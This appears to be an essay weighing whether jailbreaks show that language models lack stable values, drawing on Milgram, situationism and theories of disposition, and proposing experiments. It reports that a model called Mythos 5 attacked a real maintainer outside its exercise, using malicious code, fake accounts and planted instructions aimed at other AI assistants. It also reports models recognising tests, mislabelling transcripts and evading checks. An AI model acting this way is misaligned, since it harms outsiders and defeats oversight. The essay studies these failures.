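In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith propose that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals. To test this, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, had 14 professional actors develop characters and then go through five versions of Milgram's experiment in character, without knowing what would happen. All gave shocks above 150 volts, but nearly all refused to continue when the experimenter told them they had no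 other choice, the prompt that most resembles an order. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Fourteen actors playing characters are weak evidence about the public, but their refusals are hard to reconcile with blind obedience.

If this account is right, the volunteers put a worthwhile project ahead of a stranger's pain, which isn't exactly acting against their values. A blunt order removed their sense of choosing to contribute. Attacks that give a model a false but respectable reason may also work by setting its disposition to help against its disposition to avoid harm. In that case, a successful attack shows that one disposition is stronger than the other in an unusual situation, and the weaker one may still be real.

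Other evidence fits the account less well. The FORRT chapter says the 2014 meta-analysis, *Meta-Milgram*, found that the perceived legitimacy of the science mattered most. In fact, *Meta-Milgram* found no reliable effect of moving the study from Yale to a dingy office, and the largest effect came from whether the experimenter explicitly told participants to raise the voltage.

Another difficulty is that the volunteers who obeyed to the end often broke the experiment's rules. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports an analysis of 136 taped sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. For each shock, the volunteer had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the people who went to 450 volts followed all of these steps throughout. On average, they broke the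 rules in 48.4% of the sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which guaranteed another wrong answer. People who later quit broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences.

Someone devoted to the science would presumably take more care over the memory test. But the comparison with people who quit isn't quite fair, because rule-breaking rose sharply when the protests became intense and stayed high until the end, and those who quit missed much of that period. The tapes also can't show whether people broke the rules out of indifference, panic or a wish to get the session over with. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, makes the broader point that Milgram scored obedience mainly by the shocks and didn't ask whether people were still following the rest of the procedure. Jailbreak tests have the same limitation if they score only whether the harmful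 text appears.

### Images that mislead people

Milgram's volunteers faced a situation that obviously raised a moral question. A closer human counterpart to an unreadable attack string would be a stimulus that changes people's behavior without giving them a reason to change it.

Researchers have found a weak version of this in vision, where images altered to fool artificial networks also influence people (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*). In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that people made more mistakes. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of a picture, altered so that a network would classify them differently, and asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat. Often neither did,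 but people still picked the copy altered to be classified as a cat more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The effect is real but small. People showed a slight bias when choosing between two pictures, with neither answer being right, which is a much smaller effect than mistaking a truck for a cat. By contrast, faint changes were enough to make the network that Salvatore and colleagues studied misclassify every picture.

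This gap may exist partly because attackers have better tools against networks than against people, rather than because people are harder to fool. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate how every pixel affects its answer. Nobody can do that with a brain, so researchers design the images to fool networks and hope that some of the effect carries over to people. Sohl-Dickstein fears that future AI could generate video, sound and text aimed at one person's brain. That would be much more like a machine-optimized jailbreak, and we can't tell from present evidence how well people would resist it.

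### Do people have stable values in the first place?

Pope's argument assumes that people have good values despite their breaking points. Some philosophers, known as situationists, drew a more radical conclusion from experiments like Milgram's. In 1999, Gilbert Harman argued that we attribute far too much behavior to character and that ordinary character traits may not exist. John Doris developed the argument in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*.

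The situationists' strongest examples involve pressures too small to count as an excuse. In a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers. Only 1 of the 25 people who hadn't found a coin did. In a 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Some were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. About 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.

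Doris allows that people can have narrow, stable traits, such as honesty in exams or bravery at sea. But he doubts that honesty in exams is much evidence of honesty with money. These narrow traits resemble the stand-in for values that language models have, according to the argument from jailbreaks.

Critics have questioned some of these experiments. Attempts to replicate the coin study have failed. Lönnqvist describes evidence that researchers coached the guards in the Stanford Prison Experiment, though the guards' cruelty supposedly arose from their role alone. In Solomon Asch's studies, where actors all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, people resisted the group on about 68% of the critical trials, but textbooks emphasize the trials where they conformed. Problems with these studies don't erase the large differences in obedience between versions of Milgram's experiment.

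A statistical reply does more to rescue character. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found correlations of only about 0.2 between children's honesty in one kind of situation and in another. The psychologist Seymour Epstein later pointed out that a single act is a very noisy measure of a trait. If single acts have an average correlation of r, the average of k acts should correlate with the average of k other acts at

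kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this gives 0.83. A person's record of honesty over 20 occasions can therefore predict their record over the next 20 quite well, even if their honesty today hardly predicts their honesty tomorrow. Across the 13 OpenAI models that Jagadeesh and colleagues compared, the average correlation between tests was 0.107, for which the formula gives about 0.71. That figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that all the tests measure one trait equally well. Still, a weak correlation between any two tests doesn't show that a model, or a child, has no general character.

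According to this reply, character is a matter of average behavior, so typical behavior is the better evidence of it. But this is no reassurance about the worst case, because someone who behaves very well on average might still fail badly on the one occasion that matters.

Other philosophers object that the experiments put two good motives in conflict. The hurried students had promised to be somewhere, and Milgram's volunteers had agreed to help with research. Rachana Kamtekar argues that character lies in how someone weighs such reasons, which can't be measured by counting one kind of action. Defenders of Aristotle add that real virtue is rare, so we should expect most people to fail. That may defend the idea of virtue, but it would be awkward to defend alignment by default the same way, because it requires ordinary training to produce good values routinely.

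If the situationists are right, the comparison with humans no longer supports the optimists' view. Pope reasons that people can be made to act against their values and still have good values. If people don't have good values to begin with, they and models might both lack stable values.

### What must a value withstand?

Every value gives way to some pressures, but it can't give way to all of them and still be a value. Three ideas from philosophers' work on related problems about dispositions, desires and virtues help to show where that limit is.

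A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it, so being fragile isn't the same as breaking when struck. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's disposition to break. The glass's structure hasn't changed, and it would break if someone removed the foam and struck it. An attack suffix can seem to mask a model's disposition to refuse in the same way. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested suppressed the refusal signal but left the model's weights, and hence its disposition to refuse, unchanged.

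A test can fail to reveal a disposition that an agent has, but an agent can also pass the test without having the disposition. David Lewis imagined a sturdy foam dish that makes a noise when struck, and a person who hates the noise so much that he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever someone strikes it, but it isn't fragile, because the person does the damage. Similarly, a model may seem harmless because a separate classifier blocks its dangerous answers.

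Masking can't excuse every failure, however. Otherwise, someone could call any cruel person kind and say that circumstances always mask the kindness. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass is fragile because it would break under most ordinary knocks, even though it would survive some. By this definition, a model can have a disposition despite a few inputs that make it act otherwise, but not if nearly everything masks it. The dispute is then about which cases are relevant and how much each should count, and the optimists and their critics already disagree about that.

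In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt also considers the agent's own attitude toward a desire. He describes two addicts who both take a drug. The unwilling addict doesn't want to be moved by the craving, while the willing addict is happy with it. Frankfurt contrasts both with a "wanton," who has desires but doesn't care which of them they act on. A person who breaks under torture and hates having done so is like the unwilling addict.

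Pope appeals to something similar in saying that ChatGPT seems to have preferences against being jailbroken. A person with such an attitude usually acts on it, even at some sacrifice. The unwilling addict throws the drug away or asks a friend to lock it up. GPT-4's statement that it disliked jailbreaks involved no sacrifice, and safety training can produce such statements as directly as it produces refusals. A persona attack may also replace the attitude along with the behavior, so that the new character fully approves of what it is doing. The statement would be stronger evidence if a model that could protect itself from jailbreaks did so even when that made its task harder.

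In the 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Philip Pettit argues that some goods depend on what people would do in circumstances that never arise. If someone did you every favor you asked for but would have dropped you as soon as helping became a nuisance, they were never your friend. Honesty and respect work the same way. But the demand has limits, since someone who would leave your birthday party to save a stranger's life can still be your friend.

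By this standard, a model has a value only if it behaves well across changes that give it no good reason to act differently, such as a plain rewording or a new job description. It doesn't have to behave well on every possible string, but a clean record in ordinary use isn't enough, because that covers only the inputs that happened to arrive. Llama 2 13B does badly here, since its resistance to one attack depended on the job its system prompt described. Pettit's limits are harder to apply to a gibberish suffix. The suffix gives the model no reason to help with a poison, so a model that held the value perfectly would ignore it. But the suffix may be so unlike anything the model normally meets that failing on it is more like a seizure than a change of mind.

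### How people and models differ under attack

It isn't clear that getting people to act against their values costs more than getting models to do so. Milgram needed about an hour and two actors to get most volunteers to give what they had been told were dangerous shocks, and he didn't need to know anything about them individually. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of breaking commercial models range from $58 to an estimated $14,000 or more. The comparison is rough, because Milgram's volunteers could hear what sounded like a person in pain, whereas the models only had to write text. But if an inexpensive attack proved that a model had no values, Milgram's experiment would prove the same about most of his volunteers.

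People and models differ more in how they respond to repeated attempts. An attacker can return a model to exactly the state it was in before a failed attempt, so even a 1% chance of success per try makes eventual success likely. A person remembers the first attempt and may become suspicious, leave or call the police. Suppose the first attempt on a person also has a 1% chance of success, but each failure halves the chance that the next will work. The total chance of success then stays below 2% however long the attacker continues. The difference in eventual success comes from the person's memory of earlier attempts.

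Memory doesn't always help people resist pressure. Milgram's volunteers grew more committed with each small increase in shock level, and persistent pressure wears some people down. Companies can also partly make up for a model's lack of memory by flagging or banning users who keep attacking it. But a tester can reset a model after every failed attack, which no experimenter can do to a person, and a fair comparison of their values would account for this difference.

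The same attack can work on many copies of a model, and Milgram's script worked on 25 of 40 strangers. His result might mean that about five-eighths of people would always obey and the rest never would, or that everyone would obey about five times out of eight. The experiment can't distinguish these very different claims about human values because each person took part only once. With a model, a tester can send the same input again.

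The strongest reason to think that models' values are less secure than people's is that cruder tricks work on them. Milgram's participants faced a respected institution, a plausible purpose and an authority who took charge. We can understand why these would sway a decent person, even if we think the person should have resisted. Models sometimes give way to a request disguised by its file format, a few supplied opening words or a meaningless string of characters. The nearest human results involve finding a coin, an effect that did not replicate, and viewing altered pictures, which had only a slight effect. The gap is narrowing as models learn to resist fixed disguises, but people have no obvious equivalent to having the first words of a reply written for them and continuing from there.

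The reactions of Milgram's volunteers don't support the idea that people compare well with language models because they disown such acts afterwards. In a questionnaire he mailed out later, 44% said they were very glad to have taken part and 64% said it hadn't bothered them at all since, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and colleagues regard this happiness as what most needs explaining, and take it as further evidence that participants felt they had served science.

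However, Milgram had sent a report with the questionnaire that explained the deception and why it had been necessary. The British Psychological Society describes a critique by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who argue that this influenced the answers and that interviews recorded straight after the sessions give a more complex picture. Dolan's 2019 article mentions 91 such conversations, in which most obedient participants defended themselves by saying they hadn't believed the learner was being harmed. People make excuses for things they think would otherwise be wrong, so these excuses are some evidence of a value against cruelty, but they are very different from the remorse of the unwilling addict.

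A model usually has no memory of earlier conversations, so if someone shows it a transcript of an attack, it can only judge the text, not recall what it did. It will probably condemn the harmful answer, since safety training rewards such judgments. For that disapproval to be informative, a tester would have to let the model continue in the same conversation after the attack ends and see whether it warns someone or tries to limit the damage unprompted.

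Despite these differences, Pope's main point still holds as a point about probability. If every agent has some input that breaks it, we are about equally likely to find that one exists whether the agent's values are deep, shallow or absent. So the existence of such an input doesn't prove that a model lacks values. For the same reason, the fact that people break too doesn't show that a model's values are as deep as a person's. We are confident that most people dislike cruelty because of other evidence, including the 39 people who could have given a stranger the maximum shock and chose not to. To argue that a model has deep values, we need similar evidence about the model itself.

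## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

Critics hold that attacks succeed because safety training leaves a model with shallow values, and that the same shallowness should appear in conduct that nobody has attacked. Optimists hold that attacks get around values that still govern the rest of the model's conduct. An observation is evidence between these views only so far as one of them made it likelier than the other. For the odds that the critics are right,

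odds after = odds before × P(observation | critics are right) / P(observation | optimists are right).

Suppose someone starts at even odds between the two views, and testers then find a jailbreak in a new model after attacking it for a month. The critics had given this a 99% chance, and the optimists, who never expected perfect robustness, had given it 95%. The discovery is 1.04 times as likely under the critics' view, so belief in that view rises from 50% to 51%. Ten such discoveries on ten models would raise it to only 60%, and even that is too high, because testers reuse their methods and so the discoveries aren't independent.

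A month without a jailbreak would have been more informative. The critics gave it a 1% chance and the optimists 5%, so belief in the critics' view would fall from 50% to 17%. If developers have had years to patch the model, though, critics might give such a month a 20% chance and optimists 25%, and belief would fall only to 44%.

Optimists have good reason to expect jailbreaks because, as a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Eliciting bad contexts* points out, enough optimization of the input can make a language model say almost anything. Someone who controls the numbers that represent a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Attackers who can only choose text have less control, but the same approach works. A test can separate the two views only if each side would commit in advance to different odds on its outcome.

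### Train one property and measure the other

A researcher could train three copies of one model in different ways. The first learns only to refuse attacks. The second learns honest and considerate conduct from conversations that contain no attacks or harmful requests, and the third gets the same amount of ordinary training. The researcher would then measure how well each copy resists jailbreaks and how often it misbehaves unasked, such as by snooping or filing false reports.

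Optimists predict that the copy trained against attacks will misbehave about as often as the ordinary one. Critics can also accept that result by saying that the training added one more narrow habit. Only a clear fall in misbehavior would favor one side. It would support the critics, because it would mean that attack resistance and ordinary conduct have a common source.

The copy trained in good conduct provides a better test. If attacks work because values are shallow, deepening the values should make attacks harder, including kinds the training never covered. If attacks bypass values, deepening them should make little difference. The trait training by Jagadeesh and colleagues came close to this test, but some of their conversations included adversarial framing. If the training did make attacks harder, that would support the critics' view of what jailbreaks measure, but it would also give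 optimists a way to fix jailbreaks.

The third copy is necessary because ordinary training can weaken safeguards. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training on math or code, reasoning models began to justify fulfilling harmful requests by inventing innocent assumptions about users. Without the third copy, a researcher might attribute to the special training a change that any training would have caused. The researcher should also check how often each copy refuses harmless requests, because a copy that simply refuses more of everything will look better on both measures.

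### Follow one developer's models over time

A tester could take successive models from one developer, switch off the surrounding classifiers, and record how much effort it takes to find an attack on each model. The tester would also replay the same harmless conversations with every model and count faults such as flattery and invented results. Critics should expect everyday faults to fall most in the generations where attack resistance rises most, while optimists should expect the two changes to be nearly unrelated.

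Comparing changes between generations avoids the problem that almost everything about these models improves with time, but it leaves very little data. Five generations give only four changes, and if attack resistance and everyday faults are unrelated, the two rankings of those changes will still match exactly by chance 1 time in 24. If the tester also accepts a match with one neighboring pair swapped, the chance rises to 4 in 24, or 17%. The test would therefore need several developers, each compared only with itself.

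A developer might also start working on both problems in the same year, and the changes would then coincide even without a common cause in the model. The training experiment doesn't have this weakness, so the historical comparison is more useful for checking whether the experiment's result holds for released models.

### Look for recognition of harm during an attack

Experiments on small open models have shown that the internal harm signal survives only some types of attack. They leave open whether the signal means "this is wrong" or only "this is dangerous." To find out, a researcher could give the model each dangerous request in three versions: with no excuse, with an excuse the model can't check, and with one it can confirm from records. The signal should be equally strong in all three if it tracks danger, but weaker when the records confirm the excuse if it tracks wrongness.

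After identifying a signal of wrongness, the researcher would measure it during successful attacks of each type, then strengthen it artificially and see whether the model stops complying. Critics predict that the signal will often stay high while the model complies, and that strengthening it will change little. Optimists who think attacks deceive models predict that the signal will drop and that restoring it will bring refusals back. Persona swaps can't settle the question, because an optimist can say that the new character recognizes the harm but doesn't share the assistant's objection to it. Strengthening any signal too much can also disrupt the model in general, so the researcher needs to compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size.

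Outsiders usually can't read the activations of commercial models, but they can interrupt a model and question a copy of it. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026. During one of its security exercises with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

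Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, simulated the moment before the malicious submission. A model on a long task works partly from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let some copies of the model continue for up to 50 turns and asked others about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

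With about four edits, the copies the researchers questioned usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copies that continued working attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 copies still attacked. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked under conditions in which they called the attack harmful when asked.

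Nobody had jailbroken these models, so this is strong evidence for the critics' claim that a model can have the relevant knowledge and act against it unprompted. However, a direct question may make a model consider something it would never have considered while working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the failure may have been closer to negligence than to knowing and not caring.

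### Let the model respond to what it did

After a successful attack, a tester could restore the model's normal state by deleting the attack string or ending the role-play, while leaving the harmful answer in the conversation. The model would then go back to an unrelated task, and nobody would mention the harmful answer. The model would have tools to alert an operator and to write a warning for future copies, but using them would leave less time for the task.

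Optimists predict that the model will interrupt its work, report what happened and write a useful warning. The tester can check the warning by giving it to fresh copies of the model and repeating the attack. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the model has helped prevent a repeat. Critics predict that the model will condemn the answer if asked but otherwise carry on. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about an attack when questioned and still carried it out, so statements are poor evidence here and the tester has to count actions.

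The tester should attribute the harmful answer to the model itself in half of the runs and to a different model in the other half. If the model reacts the same way in both cases, it may be objecting to harmful text in general rather than disowning its own answer.

A model with good values could fail for several reasons. The harmful answer might lead it to continue in the same manner, so some runs should replace the answer with a neutral description. The model might also write a useless warning because it lacks skill, which the tester could check by asking for a warning about a harmless nuisance. People should also check a sample of any grades that a model assigns, because Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later.

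### Obstruct an agent's goal

Pope proposed judging a system by whether it moves toward the inputs that would break it. To test an agent this way, a tester gives it a long task, blocks every permitted way to finish, and leaves open a forbidden way that nobody mentions. The tester varies how easy the forbidden way is. Optimists predict that the agent will report that it is stuck, however easy cheating would be, while critics predict that it will cheat more often as cheating becomes easier.

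Järviniemi and colleagues built something close to this, with 100 simulated security challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it stopped before that point, why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
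| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical. It might well do worse where attacking is easier, and a tester who counted only completed attacks would have no reason to suspect this.

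Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence for this hadn't grown stronger. In effect, it came to believe the kind of false story that a jailbreaker would otherwise have to supply. One of Pope's commenters had predicted that agents with persistent goals would find ways around their own constraints, and Mythos 5's behavior is the closest match that researchers have documented in detail.

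Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs, so the simulation didn't create the problem. But every challenge told the model to attack something, so it might have mistaken a forbidden target for part of the exercise. A version with ordinary office work would avoid this confusion if the tester states the limits plainly and confirms that a copy of the model can repeat them. To connect the result to jailbreaks, the tester should also measure how well the same models resist attacks. If the models that resist attacks are also the ones that stop because an action is harmful, jailbreaks are better evidence about values than optimists think.

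### How rare a failure can a test exclude?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

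p ≈ 3/N.

A thousand clean trials exclude only failure rates above about 0.3%. To exclude rates above 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about three billion clean trials. If each trial were an hour of work by an agent, a million copies running at once would take about four months to finish them. For Opus 5.5, if each of the 100 scenarios counts as one independent trial, a clean record excludes only rates above 3%. Running the same scenarios again would provide more evidence about those scenarios but little about different ones.

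The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader catches only a fraction s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sN), so a grader that misses half doubles it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much these assumptions can matter. It reports a search of 481 million transcripts that found no new incident as severe as the four already known, which would give a bound of about six in a billion. But the first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, mainly for signs of internet access. If only those runs could have led to a break-in, the bound is about one in three million, and even that holds only if Claude, which did the closer review, missed nothing.

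Methods like the one Angell and colleagues used can estimate how often a rare failure occurs from far fewer samples, but the tester must know which failure to look for. The search is also difficult because, as Xun and colleagues point out, most serious misbehavior either happens or doesn't. If an agent never tries to hack a website, a search program has no measure of how close it came to trying.

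### When the model recognizes the test

All five tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but many models can tell the two apart. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

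These figures measure what a model can do when asked, but a model busy with a task may never consider the question. The answers also depended partly on which model had written the transcript, even when the researchers replaced as many as the last nine messages. This complicates replay studies, because conversations with an older model may keep traces of it that affect how real they look.

Test recognition can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a rate of 2%. An older model that never suspects a test and misbehaves in 4% of runs will look twice as bad. But if the new model doesn't suspect a test in real use, it will misbehave there more than twice as often as the older one.

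The best evidence that this could be happening comes from AISI's 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

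A model can also notice that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its values. It may then behave worse than usual, because no real person can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Recognizing the setup may have had the opposite effect on Opus 5.5 in the same experiment, making it look better than it is.

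Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test matters less than this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output identified the situation as a test. But a model's output may not reflect what it has recognized. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in six open models, the internal signal of being in a test often did not match the model's statements about it. A researcher with access to the activations could suppress that signal and see whether behavior changes. In 2025, Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then acted as it did with real users. It is less clear how well the method works on a model that has learned to recognize tests by itself.

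### What could current methods miss?

Anthropic's most detailed case that its models are safe is in its *Risk Report* (2026), which separates misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Critics think jailbreaks give a glimpse of this kind of misalignment, which an average over ordinary use could easily miss.

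In March 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's arguments and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low (METR 2026). But it thought that the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehavior. METR relied partly on typical behavior, saying it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

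By October, METR was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, still thought the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had no independent measurements to settle the matter.

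Good scores on alignment tests don't settle which view is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game such tests. If it has, both views predict a good score, so the score does little to favor one over the other. METR's main reason for reassurance also weakens as models become more capable, whichever view is right.
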